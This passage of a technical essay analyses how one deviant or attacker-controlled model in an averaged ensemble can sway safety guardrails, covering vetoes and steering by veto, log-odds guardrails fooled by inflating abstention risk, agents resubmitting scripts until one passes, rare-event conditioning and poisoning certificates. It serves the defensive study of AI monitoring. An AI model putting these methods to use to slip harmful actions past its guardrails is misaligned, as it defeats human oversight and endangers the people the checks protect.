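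An operator can at least set weights by origin. Suppose 60 of the 100 models descend from one base model and the other 40 from four others. With equal weights, a fault in the first base model gives W = 0.6. If the descendants of each base model instead share a total weight of 0.2, the same fault gives W = 0.2, and adding more descendants doesn't change it. The operator needs to know which models are related, and the Google and Writer pair shows that public information may not be enough.

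### Sampling a committee

A Bayesian average may include far more theories than any system can evaluate. One shortcut is to draw ten theories at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and average them equally. If deviant theories have a total posterior probability of 0.01, the chance that none of the ten is deviant is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. In the remaining 9.6% of draws, at least one deviant theory is included and has a weight of at least 0.1.

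In the hospital example, if every honest theory puts the risk of harm at 2%, the estimate from a committee with one deviant can be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The full average can only range from 1.98% to 2.98%.

The original bound still holds on average over draws. Each seat has a 1% chance of going to a deviant, so the expected deviant share of the committee is 1%, although most committees have no deviants and a few have ten times that share. Since the committee's prediction is an arithmetic average, its expected value over all possible draws equals the full average's prediction, which deviants can move by at most 0.01.

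How reassuring this is depends on how the hospital uses the committee. If a random member writes the one script the hospital needs, the committee's size doesn't matter, because drawing ten theories and then one of the ten is the same as drawing one theory directly. The chance of getting a deviant is 1% either way. If the administrator acts on the committee's estimate, the relevant figure is the 9.6% chance of an estimate that may be badly wrong.

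It also matters how often the system draws a new committee. If it draws one for every question, about one question in ten gets a committee with a deviant, and this is almost certain to happen at least once in 100 questions. If the hospital draws one committee and keeps it for years, there is a 90.4% chance that no answer is ever affected and a 9.6% chance that every answer is exposed. The average over draws is then an average over hospitals, which no single hospital experiences. The same applies to an ensemble of networks trained once from different random seeds, if each training run has some small chance of producing a deviant.

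The deviant share varies less in larger committees. Its standard deviation is the square root of w(1 − w)/n, which for w = 1% is about 3.1 percentage points with ten members and 0.3 with a thousand. A committee of a thousand will almost certainly include some deviants, but their total weight will usually be close to 1%.

All of this assumes that the hypotheses are drawn from the posterior. The design that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper can use a similar kind of averaging. To answer a hard question, the Predictor can average over a small set of relevant statements proposed by a second learned component, the Explainer. If a component like that proposed deviant hypotheses 5% of the time when their true posterior probability was 1%, a committee of ten would include at least one in about 40% of draws. The expected weight on deviant hypotheses would be 0.05, so the bound of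 0.01 would fail even on average, unless the system corrected each hypothesis's weight for how often the Explainer proposes it.

### A network trained to imitate the average

Running 100 models on every question takes a lot of computation, and an exact average over all plausible theories is infeasible. The usual approach is therefore to train one network to reproduce the average's predictions, which engineers call distillation when the average comes from existing models. This network may be very good, but like the Predictor it has, in effect, a weight of one, so the bound gives no protection.

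To recover something like the bound, one has to show that the network stays close to the average. Write s for the network's prediction on some question, p for the exact average and ε for the total variation distance between them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so

TV(s, q) ≤ TV(s, p) + TV(p, q) ≤ ε + w.

With w = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the network's probability for any event is within 1.5 percentage points of the honest average. Establishing ε is difficult for three reasons.

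First, ε has to be small on the question at hand, but training only makes it small on average. An average distance of 0.001 could mean a distance of 0.001 on every question, or perfect imitation on 999 questions out of 1,000 and a completely wrong answer on the other one.

Second, the operator can't determine the error from the training loss. Networks like these usually learn by minimizing log loss, whose expected value is the uncertainty in the target plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and network. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0002 guarantees a distance of at most 0.01. But a loss of 0.30 could be all uncertainty, or it could be 0.29 of uncertainty and 0.01 of divergence, which would allow a distance of up to 0.07. If the 100 models still exist, the operator can run them and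 measure the distance directly. For a posterior over all theories, nobody can compute the target, so the limit on ε would have to come from a proof.

Third, tests only cover questions like the test questions. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen questions produces a distance above 0.01, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of questions from the same source would. An attacker's questions don't come from that source, and because of underspecification, passing the test is weak evidence about them.

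A proven bound ε on the gap between a network's output and the explicit average gives weaker protection than the average itself. In the explicit average, a deviant member of weight 0.01 can't lower the probability of harm by more than 1% of its honest value. A network with ε = 0.01 may output zero for a harm to which the average gives 1%.

Bengio and colleagues limit the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, if their assumptions hold. They don't try to prove a small ε for every question. They say the network's direct answers may be brittle in unfamiliar situations, and accept that limited computing power keeps it from matching the posterior exactly. For their safety argument, they group possible Predictors with similar training loss and examine what share of each group is dangerous, so a low loss alone doesn't establish safety. Their result is closer to a committee of one with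 a small chance of being deviant than to a cap on the error in each answer.

That argument leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One wrong estimate about one maintenance script could easily be such a mistake. An operator who still has the 100 models can guard against it by running all of them when the stakes are high and using the single network for everything else, as long as the network doesn't decide which questions are high-stakes.

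## Decisions made by comparing a probability with a threshold

In the earlier example, where the blocking threshold was 2.5%, a shift of less than one percentage point was enough to reverse the software's decision. Such a decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, so one member can reverse it more easily when the honest average is already close to the threshold.

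### Which decisions one member can flip

Take the rule "block the action if p(harm) is at least τ". Left to themselves, the honest members would block whenever q is at least τ. The deviant member can put the mixture anywhere from (1 − w)q to (1 − w)q + w, so it can cause a block whenever the top of that range reaches τ:

(1 − w)q + w ≥ τ, which means q ≥ (τ − w)/(1 − w).

It can prevent a block whenever the bottom of the range is below τ:

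(1 − w)q < τ, which means q < τ/(1 − w).

For any honest average between these two limits, the deviant member decides the outcome. With w = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Threshold τ | Honest averages it can push into blocking | Honest averages it can pull out of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | from 4.04% up to 5% | from 5% up to 5.05% |
| 1% | from 0% up to 1% | from 1% up to 1.01% |

The two ranges together are always w/(1 − w) wide, which is just over one percentage point here. False alarms take up a fraction 1 − τ of that width and misses take up τ, so with a low threshold nearly all of it is false alarms. For a guardrail, false alarms are better than misses. At a threshold of 5%, the deviant member cannot get a script through if the honest average gives it 5.05% or more.

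This reassurance is weaker if an attacker has replaced a member that used to be useful. The mixture can then fall by up to w compared with the intact ensemble, so the attacker may be able to release a script to which the intact ensemble gave a probability between τ and τ + w. For example, silencing the only correct model lowered the estimate from 2.88% to 1.98%, which would release the script if the threshold were 2.5%.

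How often the deviant member can flip a decision depends on where the honest averages lie. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the deviant member could flip the decision on about one script in ten at a threshold of 5%. If most of the hospital's scripts have an honest average near 0.1%, the deviant member could flip almost no decisions at a threshold of 5%, but almost all of them at 1%.

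People will probably want low thresholds. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among risky options, over 10,000 episodes. With the guardrail that used the posterior average, the agent never died when the rejection threshold was small but died often when it was larger. Even with a guardrail that had access to the true theory, the agent died often at a threshold of 10%. This is probably because risk accumulates over repeated actions. Twenty independent actions with a 10% risk each have an 88% chance of causing harm at least once. With a 1% risk each, the chance is still 18%.

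### Vetoes, and steering by veto

When τ is no larger than w, the deviant member can veto any action by outputting 100%. This contributes w to the mixture, which is enough to reach the threshold even if every other member outputs zero.

One veto only stops a script from running, but a deviant member can choose which script runs by vetoing all the others. Suppose an AI agent proposes ten scripts for the same job, with honest averages between 0.1% and 0.9%, and the threshold is 1%. The honest members would allow all ten. The deviant member outputs 100% for nine of them and zero for the tenth, so only the tenth can run. The deviant member can do this every time, whereas if the system had drawn one of the ten scripts from a mixture, it could have changed the outcome in at most one case in a hundred.

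The deviant member still can't get a script passed if the honest members put its risk at 1.01% or more, and they gave the winning script a low risk. So this kind of steering is dangerous mainly when the acceptable options differ in some way that the honest members don't count as harm, or that they all misjudge. For example, if every honest member had settled on the "recorded harm" theory, the deviant member could veto every script except one that tampers with the records.

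A deviant member can steer more strongly by veto if the agent keeps proposing scripts until one passes. Suppose that one acceptable proposal in a thousand is of the kind the member favours. By vetoing all the others, it gets such a script after about a thousand proposals on average. If the operator stops the process after ten proposals, the chance that at least one is of that kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0%. The system then needs a default for when all ten fail, and the deviant member can force that default by vetoing them all. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a cosmetic update, but perhaps not for an urgent security patch.

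A model that gives a 100% probability of harm to scripts the other 99 rate as safe would be easy to spot if someone checked the individual predictions. When the threshold τ is well below the model's weight w, a less extreme estimate is enough. The model can block an action that the others give zero probability of harm with an estimate of only τ/w. At a threshold of 0.1% and a weight of 1%, that is 10%, which might be mistaken for caution.

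The obvious remedy is to keep w well below τ. With 200 equally weighted models and a threshold of 1%, one deviant member can block only actions whose honest average is already at least 0.50%. With a threshold of 0.1%, it would take more than a thousand models just to prevent one member from blocking every action, and five deviant models in a thousand could still do so together. These counts hold only if the models don't share a fault.

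### Picking the most probable option

Many systems have no fixed threshold and simply act on the most probable answer. Suppose the ensemble diagnoses a server fault and a technician replaces whichever part is the likeliest cause. Call the honest favourite A, its closest rival B, and the honest lead d = q(A) − q(B). If the deviant member puts all its probability on B, the lead becomes

(1 − w)d − w,

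which is negative when d is below w/(1 − w). With w = 0.01, a lead of less than 1.01 percentage points is not safe. If several rivals are within that distance of A, the deviant member can choose which of them wins.

Replacing an honest member can overturn a lead of up to 2w in the intact ensemble, because the leading option can lose up to w while another option gains up to w. Suppose the intact ensemble gives a 41% probability that the disk is at fault and 39.5% that the network card is, and one of its 100 models gives the disk 100%. If an attacker makes that model give the network card 100% instead, the disk falls to 40%, the network card rises to 40.5%, and the technician replaces the wrong part.

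Rankings can be this fragile without any attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's choices between pairs of answers, and found that removing two human evaluations swapped the models in first and second place. Chatbot Arena doesn't rank models by averaging probabilities, but it has the same weakness, because a tiny change in two close scores can reverse their order.

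### Vote margins and poisoned training data

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, turned this arithmetic into a guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k separate parts and trained one classifier on each. They assigned each example to a part using a hash, a number computed from the example itself, so adding or removing other examples cannot move it. For each new input, every classifier votes for one label, and the label with the most votes wins.

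Since the parts don't overlap, adding or removing one training example can affect only one classifier. In the worst case, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin between them by two. Levine and Feizi therefore certify that a prediction will stay the same if the number of additions and removals is at most half its margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. If 60 of 100 classifiers vote for one label and 35 for the next, the margin is 25, so 12 additions or removals can't change the result. Altering an example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version and adds a new one.

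This is the 2w rule applied to votes. A vote is a prediction that puts all its probability on one label, the share of votes is the arithmetic average, and each classifier has a weight of 1/k. Twelve deviant classifiers have a total weight of 0.12 and can reverse a lead of up to 0.24, so they can't reverse the actual lead of 0.25.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the corresponding figure was nine. The small number of training images each classifier receives helps to explain the gap. Certifying a prediction against 500 changes takes a margin of at least 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 classifiers, which leaves each with about 60 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. That may be enough to recognise a digit, but a classifier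 trained on so few photographs is likely to be poor, and poor classifiers seldom agree by a wide margin.

Levine and Feizi can calculate a limit on W, the total weight of the deviant members, from the number of poisoned examples, while the operator of an ordinary ensemble can only guess at it. Bagging, the standard way to train an ensemble, gives each member a random sample of the data, so one poisoned example can reach many members. But training the classifiers on separate data, as Levine and Feizi do, protects only against bad data, and W would be 1 again if all the classifiers started from the same compromised base model.

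Later work looked for better guarantees from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each part of the data serve several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible when they use the most data-efficient learner, if its conjecture about the limits of any defence is true. Levine and Feizi's count assumes that a single bad example can capture a classifier's whole vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses white-box knowledge of the networks' internal workings to measure the worst case for attacks that change only the labels.

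*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to language models and tests it against an actual attack, which altered 10% of a dataset of human preferences to make the trained model bring up a chosen subject, such as Starbucks. For the small model OLMo-1B at a low sampling temperature, the attack succeeded between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the subject. An ensemble of 20 models that voted on every token reduced this to below 2%. If the altered examples were scattered over all 20 parts of the data, every member had learned from some of them, so a count of affected members would have guaranteed nothing. The ensemble can therefore do much better than its certificate guarantees, at least against an attack that wasn't designed to defeat it.

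### Picking the least harmful candidate

Suppose the agent proposes several scripts and the software runs the one with the lowest estimated risk. Let q* be the lowest honest average among the candidates. The most the deviant member can do to that candidate is raise its estimate to (1 − w)q* + w. For another candidate, with honest average q′, the least it can do is lower the estimate to (1 − w)q′. The software runs the second candidate only if its estimate is no higher than the first one's, so

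(1 − w)q′ ≤ (1 − w)q* + w, which means q′ ≤ q* + w/(1 − w).

The deviant member can add at most w/(1 − w) to the risk as the honest members estimate it, or 1.01 percentage points when w = 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If the software minimises expected downtime instead, and downtime can range from 0 to 48 hours, the chosen script's expected downtime is at most about 29 minutes longer than the best script's, by the same estimate. If a member is replaced, the limit is 2w times the range of possible values, measured by the intact ensemble's estimates.

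The deviant member can therefore change the choice with certainty, but only when the honest estimates are close, which limits the damage. This is reassuring if the honest members have estimated everything that matters, but less so if all the risks are small. With candidates at 0.1% and 1.1%, the deviant member can raise the first estimate to 1.099% and leave the second at 1.089%, so the software runs the second script, which the honest members estimate to be eleven times as risky. If every candidate is below 1%, the deviant member can choose freely among them, just as it could with vetoes.

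A fixed threshold can stop the process by blocking every script, whereas this rule always runs one. The operator could combine the two by picking the script with the lowest estimated probability of harm and running it only if that estimate is below 5%. If the best script's honest average is below 4.04%, one deviant member of weight 0.01 can't prevent the software from running a script, and the script that runs is at most 1.01 percentage points riskier than the best.

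### The Scientist AI's guardrail

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 is close to the simple threshold rule, but it can also reject an output that would be harmful under even one reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

They also suggest rejecting a question if the system gives its premise a very low probability, because the answer may be unreliable. A deviant member can defeat this check more easily, because it has to raise a low probability, which is the kind of change a single member can make most easily. If the check rejects premises with a probability below 0.1%, a member of weight 0.01 can raise any premise above that threshold.

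In the 2026 version of the plan, the Predictor estimates two probabilities of a specified harm for each answer, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, one of 1% has about −4.6, and one in a million has about −13.8. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Only the risk that the answer adds matters. If a patient is likely to die whatever the system does, the high risk of death is no reason to withhold an answer that doesn't affect it.

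The plan has a single Predictor and doesn't propose averaging at this point. But suppose an operator computed both risks with the ensemble of 100 models. The honest members' average harm probability is 0.5% if the system answers and one in a million if it abstains. A deviant member outputs a harm probability of 0 for answering and 1 for abstaining.

| | Harm if it answers | Harm if it abstains | Increase in log-odds from answering |
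|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.5% | 0.0001% | +8.5 |
| Mixture | 0.495% | 1.0001% | −0.7 |

Under the honest members' predictions, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 5,000, so the guardrail would withhold the answer at any sensible α. Under the mixture's predictions, answering roughly halves the odds, so the guardrail releases the answer at any positive α. The deviant member caused this difference almost entirely by raising the estimated risk of abstaining about ten-thousandfold.

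With an absolute threshold, a deviant member that inflates small probabilities mostly causes false alarms. In the comparison, the same inflation can hide danger, because the guardrail judges the answer against the inflated number. If α = 1, for example, the odds of harm can grow by a factor of about 2.7. The honest members alone would release an answer only if its risk were below about 2.7 in a million. With the deviant member present, the guardrail can release answers whose risk the honest members put at up to 2.7%.

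The member can also block a harmless answer by inflating the risk of answering. When both honest risks are small, it therefore controls the decision in both directions, which it could not do with a simple threshold.

The 2026 design limits how close to 0 or 1 a probability can get before the guardrail takes its logarithm. This avoids infinite values, but it doesn't make the guardrail any harder to fool. A limit of 0.1% would also make the guardrail less sensitive to real danger. The honest increase would shrink from 8.5 to 1.6, because the guardrail would treat the one-in-a-million risk as 0.1%, while the mixture's −0.7 would stay the same.

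Adding an absolute threshold to the comparison would help. The deviant member can lower the risk of answering by at most 1% of its honest value, so a second rule that blocks any answer with a risk of 0.4% or more would still block this one, at 0.495%. But that rule would also block some answers in cases where the risk is high anyway, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

It may be better not to have the ensemble estimate the abstention risk. The 2026 design assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and requires a separate analysis for settings where abstaining carries its own risk. An operator who has checked this assumption can fix the abstention risk at one in a million and let the ensemble estimate only the risk of answering. In the example, the increase then stays at about 8.5. If the ensemble ever estimated the abstention risk at 1%, that would be a reason to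 call a person, since the design's assumption would no longer seem to hold.

The example also bears on the argument that a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated underestimates. In an ensemble, one member that always assigns probability 1 to harm from abstaining would supply that coordination by itself, with no plan or memory of earlier questions. The argument concerns how rarely training would produce such a Predictor, so the example doesn't refute it. But the example does mean that a guardrail wouldn't automatically become safer with more members.

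### Leaving a margin around the threshold

To guarantee that no script with an honest risk of 5% or more will run, the operator has to set the threshold below 5%. For a member that was bad from the start, (1 − w) × 5% = 4.95% is low enough, and the change blocks very few extra scripts. For a replaced member, the threshold has to fall by the full w, to 4%, to block every script that the intact ensemble would have put at 5% or more. At a target of 1%, the same subtraction gives a threshold of zero, so the software blocks every script.

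The Scientist AI plan uses margins of this kind for a different error, the gap between the network's output and the exact Bayesian average. The two margins add up, so with a gap of at most half a percentage point and a replaced member of weight 0.01, the threshold for a target of 5% would be 3.5%.

The deviant member can still push estimates across a lower threshold. The operator can instead have a person decide the cases between "allow" and "block". Suppose the software allows a script below 4.04%, blocks it at 5% or above, and refers everything in between to the administrator. One deviant member can no longer turn a script that the honest members would allow into one that the software blocks, or the reverse. It can still turn "allow" into "refer" and "refer" into "block". Because there are now two thresholds, it can affect about twice as many scripts, but each change does less harm. Its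 best tactic may be to cause so many referrals that the administrator stops reading them carefully.

When the task is to pick the most probable answer, the equivalent is to return more than one answer if the highest probabilities are close. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, developed a rule that does this. With two options, it returns both if their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, where ε is a number the operator chooses. With more options, it also takes into account how many are near the top. They prove that if two sets of probabilities are less than ε apart, the rule's answers for both have at least one option in common. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each option.

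Replacing a member of weight w can move the mixture by at most w√2 in Euclidean distance. With 100 equal models, an operator can therefore set ε just above 0.0141, and an attacker who replaces one model can't make the ensemble return an answer that shares no option with the intact ensemble's answer. If there are two options, the ensemble then returns both whenever one leads by less than about one percentage point.

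Soloff and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.05. For each picture, they left out each of 500 training images in turn and counted how often the new answer had no label in common with the old one. For the worst picture, this happened every time with a single network and 96.6% of the time with an average of 1,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Using the new rule without averaging didn't help. With the rule and averaging together, it never happened for any picture. The combination returned 1.018 labels per picture on average and gave only the correct label for 88.6% of pictures, compared with 89.3% for averaging alone.

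An overlap is a modest guarantee, however. If the intact ensemble returns "disk" and the corrupted one returns "disk or network card", the technician still has to choose. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) reports a much less impressive improvement under a stricter measure that penalises any difference between the two sets.

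The experiments mainly used verbal autopsies, in which a classifier infers a cause of death from an interview with the relatives. Averaging over random halves of the data made unstable classifiers much steadier, but it could make stable ones less steady. For one decision tree, averaging raised the average instability from 0.002 to 0.013 when single examples were removed, though it lowered it from 0.317 to 0.125 when the whole dataset was resampled. The added instability came from using a finite number of random samples, whose noise can push a borderline case across the threshold. A randomly drawn committee of theories would add the same kind of noise to a guardrail.

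A system that must give exactly one answer can fall back on a source the attacker can't reach. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does this for language models that look up documents before they answer, when an attacker may have planted some of the documents. The model reads the documents in separate groups, and the system adds up the next-token probabilities from each group. If the leading token is ahead by more than a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without documents. An attacker with little weight can still force the fallback when the lead is only slightly above the margin, but can't choose what the fallback is.

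### Randomised decisions

The abrupt change at the threshold disappears if the chance of blocking rises gradually with the estimate. Software can do this by picking a new threshold at random for each decision, say evenly between 3% and 7%. A script with an estimated risk of 3% or less always runs, one at 7% or more never does, and one at 5% has an even chance. In general, if the thresholds are spread evenly over a range of width s, a shift of w in the estimate changes the chance of blocking by at most w/s. Here the limit is 0.01/0.04, or 25 percentage points. For a script with an honest average of 5%, the deviant member can raise the chance of blocking from 50% to 73.75% or lower it to 48.75%.

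A wider range reduces the deviant member's influence further. In the extreme case, the software blocks each script with a probability equal to its estimated risk, and the deviant member can change the outcome at most 1% of the time, the same limit as when the system samples a single output. But a script with a 50% risk of harm would then run half the time, which no hospital would accept.

Changing the shape of the curve doesn't avoid this trade-off. If the operator wants every script at 1% estimated risk to run and every script at 5% to be blocked, the chance of blocking must rise from 0 to 100% within four percentage points. Some one-point increase in estimated risk must therefore raise the chance of blocking by at least 25 percentage points. Randomising spreads the deviant member's influence over more scripts and makes it less decisive for each one, but it can't separate safe scripts sharply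 from unsafe ones while keeping that influence small.

Randomised decisions also let an agent resubmit a script until it passes. A script with an estimated risk of 6% has a 75% chance of being stopped each time, so an agent that submits it ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. The software could store its decision for each script, but the agent could change a comment in the code and submit it as new. Keeping one secret threshold for a week would stop simple retries, but an agent could then find the threshold by submitting scripts of varying risk.

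Randomising the threshold only partly protects against vetoes. Suppose the operator draws thresholds uniformly between 0 and 2%, and the honest members' average estimate for a script is 0.1%. The honest members would block it 5% of the time. A deviant member of weight 0.01 can raise the ensemble's estimate to 1.099%, which raises the chance of blocking to 55%. The deviant member can no longer be certain of blocking a script, but if the agent keeps proposing scripts until one passes, it can still make the scripts it favours more likely to be chosen by blocking more than half of the others.

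## Rare events and choices that depend on them

The deviant member can change a threshold decision only when the honest average is near the threshold. When a decision depends on an event much rarer than w, the member can almost always change it, because the additive bound allows a shift many times larger than the event's probability.

Suppose the honest members would write a script that sends patient records to an outside server once in a billion requests, and a deviant member of weight 0.01 writes one every time. The mixture gives such a script a probability of

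0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

which is ten million times too high. A hospital that makes 1,000 requests a year would wait a million years, on average, for the honest members to leak its records. With the deviant member in the ensemble, it would wait about five weeks.

The mixture can be any multiple of the honest average, as shown earlier, but the floor of (1 − w)q(A) means that the honest average can't be much larger than the mixture:

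q(A) ≤ p(A) / (1 − w).

Low readings are therefore more informative than high ones. With w = 0.01, if the mixture gives a harm a probability of one in a million, the honest average is at most 1.01 in a million. If the mixture gives it a probability of 1%, the honest average could be anything from zero to 1.01%.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from this weakness and replaces the average with a rule that has a ratio bound.

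### Choosing between two small risks

The hospital has two plans for moving its records to a new system. The honest members' average probability of losing all the records is 0.00001 under plan A and 0.00002 under plan B, so they would choose A. The deviant member puts the probability at 1 under A and 0 under B.

| | Honest average | Deviant member | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0100099 |
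| Plan B | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.0000198 |

The mixture makes A look about 500 times as risky as B, so the hospital chooses B. As with the earlier choice among scripts, the deviant member can reverse the choice unless the honest averages differ by more than w/(1 − w). Here they differ by only 0.00001.

With n equally weighted members, w/(1 − w) is 1/(n − 1), so the ensemble needs more than 100,000 members to prevent a reversal, and at most one of them can be deviant.

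With w = 0.01, the deviant member can reverse the ranking without an extreme estimate, by giving A a risk of 0.1% and B a risk of zero.

Choosing B over A causes one extra disaster in 100,000 such choices, which a single hospital would probably never notice. The same member can do more damage if there is a plan C with an honest risk of 1%. Suppose the member assigns disaster a probability of 100% under A and B and 0% under C. The mixture then gives A a risk of about 1.001%, B 1.002% and C 0.99%, so the hospital chooses C, which is a thousand times as risky as A.

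Such small risks are hard to estimate, which can limit how much the honest ranking matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used 900 test queries to forecast the risk of harmful output over 90,000 queries, and 86% of its forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. If estimates for the hospital's plans are no better, a factor of two between A and B may mean little. But a comparison can be more accurate than either estimate, for example when B is the same as A with one extra risky step. Even a rough estimate is good enough to tell A from C.

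### Large stakes

Expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability, so when a possible loss is large, a small shift in its probability can change the expected loss by a large amount. Suppose losing all the records would cost $100 million. The expected loss under plan A is $1,000 according to the honest average. The deviant member can lower this figure to $990 or raise it to about $1 million.

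A hospital that pays for any protection costing less than the loss it expects to avoid would then spend up to $1 million to remove a risk with an expected loss of $1,000. Keeping the error below $1,000 requires a weight of at most 0.00001, or about 100,000 equal members. A possible loss ten times larger would require ten times as many members.

A deviant member can make the hospital reckless as well as too cautious, by inflating an action's benefits instead of its losses. Suppose a supplier proposes an emergency change that will cost $200,000 in downtime, and the honest members assign a one-in-a-million chance that it prevents an attack costing $100 million. Its expected benefit is then $100. If the deviant member assigns probability 1 to the change preventing such an attack, the expected benefit under the mixture rises to about $1 million and the hospital goes ahead. An attacker who controls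 a member can therefore get an action approved by presenting it as the prevention of a disaster, and the member needs less weight as the imagined disaster gets larger.

### Conditioning on a rare event

The deviant member can hide a danger when the ensemble conditions on a rare event, taking the event as given and recalculating its other probabilities. In the cases discussed so far, the member could inflate a small probability but could hardly hide a danger.

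The conditional probability of A given E is p(A and E)/p(E). Substituting the mixture into the top and bottom gives

p(A | E) = [(1 − w) q(A and E) + w r(A and E)] / [(1 − w) q(E) + w r(E)].

Since q(A and E) is q(E) times q(A | E), and likewise for r, this becomes

p(A | E) = (1 − w′) q(A | E) + w′ r(A | E), where w′ = w r(E) / [(1 − w) q(E) + w r(E)].

The result is still a mixture of the honest and deviant answers, but the deviant member's weight is now w′, the updated weight that Bayes' rule gives a theory that predicted E with probability r(E).

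Suppose that after a script has run, the backup server reports an unusual error code. The honest average had given this code a probability of one in a million, and the deviant member had given it 50%. With w = 0.01,

w′ = 0.005 / (0.00000099 + 0.005) ≈ 0.9998.

A member that started with 1% of the weight now has nearly all of it. If the honest members put the chance of lost backups at 60% when this code appears, and the deviant member puts it at zero, the ensemble predicts a risk of about 0.012%.

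The floor still holds for the joint event "the code appears and the backups are lost", which has a probability of 0.6 in a million under the honest average and 0.594 in a million under the mixture. But the deviant member has raised the probability of the code about five-thousandfold. Dividing the joint probability by the code's inflated probability makes the risk of losing the backups when the code appears look negligible.

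*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) explains that the conclusions are the same whether the starting weight is fixed at 1% or treated as uncertain with an expected value of 1%. An operator who doubts that 1% was the right weight therefore can't soften the result just by treating the weight as uncertain.

A large update can be correct. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bag of 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips ten heads in a row. Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the odd coin from 1/102 to 0.91, because a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. A theory should likewise gain weight when it predicted an event to which the other theories gave a very low probability.

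Conditioning on E multiplies the odds on the deviant member by r(E)/q(E). If those odds start at 1 to 99, the member ends up with half the weight when it gave E 99 times the probability that the honest average did.

It can't do this for every possible observation, because its probabilities add up to one. If observations follow the honest average, the expected value of r(E)/q(E) is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the ratio has at most a 1 in 99 chance of reaching 99 on any given observation. For the ratio of 500,000 in the example, the limit is 1 in 500,000.

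The deviant member also loses weight when it guesses wrong. Each time a script runs and the error code doesn't appear, the odds on that member halve. Ten wrong guesses reduce its weight to about 0.00001, but if the code appears on the eleventh run, the weight jumps to 0.83. If the code first appears after twenty wrong guesses, the weight rises to only about 0.005.

These limits assume that nobody is arranging the evidence. An attacker who controls the member may also be able to cause the error code, perhaps by having a script write it to the log. The code's one-in-a-million rarity also gives no protection when the administrator asks a hypothetical question, such as "suppose this code appeared, would the backups be safe?", because the code never has to appear. An AI agent that can choose which hypothetical questions the ensemble answers can look for the ones on which the deviant member dominates.

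### Contaminated priors

Statisticians have studied nearly the same problem for priors. Because a prior is often someone's rough judgement, they ask how far the conclusions could move if a small part of it were wrong. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) apply Huber's contamination formula to the prior. The contaminated prior is (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the stated prior and the contamination q corresponds to the deviant member's r. They look for the range of posterior probabilities as q varies, first over all distributions and then over narrower classes, such as symmetric distributions with a single peak.

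The range depends on how surprising the data are. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, traces the question to work by Huber in 1973 and gives a numerical example with ε = 0.1. An unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and a measurement of it has normal noise with variance 1. For each measurement, Sivaganesan takes the interval with 95% posterior probability under the stated prior and calculates how far contamination can move that probability. It stays between 94.5% and 95.1% for a measurement of 1, but can range from 86.1% to 96.3% for a measurement of 3. A measurement of 3 is only mildly surprising, since under the stated prior about 8% of measurements are at least that far from zero.

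Sivaganesan requires the contaminated prior to keep a single peak in its original place. This requirement is sensible when the contamination represents an expert's honest vagueness, but an operator can't impose it on a deviant member. Without it, the contamination can put all its probability on one value just outside the interval, at the end nearer the measurement. For a measurement of 3, the formula for w′, with densities in place of probabilities, then gives the contamination a weight of 0.42, and the interval's posterior probability drops to about 55%.

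*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) gives a more general limit, which covers replaced members as well as added ones. If the prior moves by a total variation distance d, the posterior moves by at most 2d/Z, where Z is the probability of the evidence under the original prior. If d is 0.01 and the evidence has probability 0.5, the posterior can move by at most 0.04. If the evidence has probability one in a million, the limit is 20,000, which rules nothing out because a total variation distance never exceeds 1.

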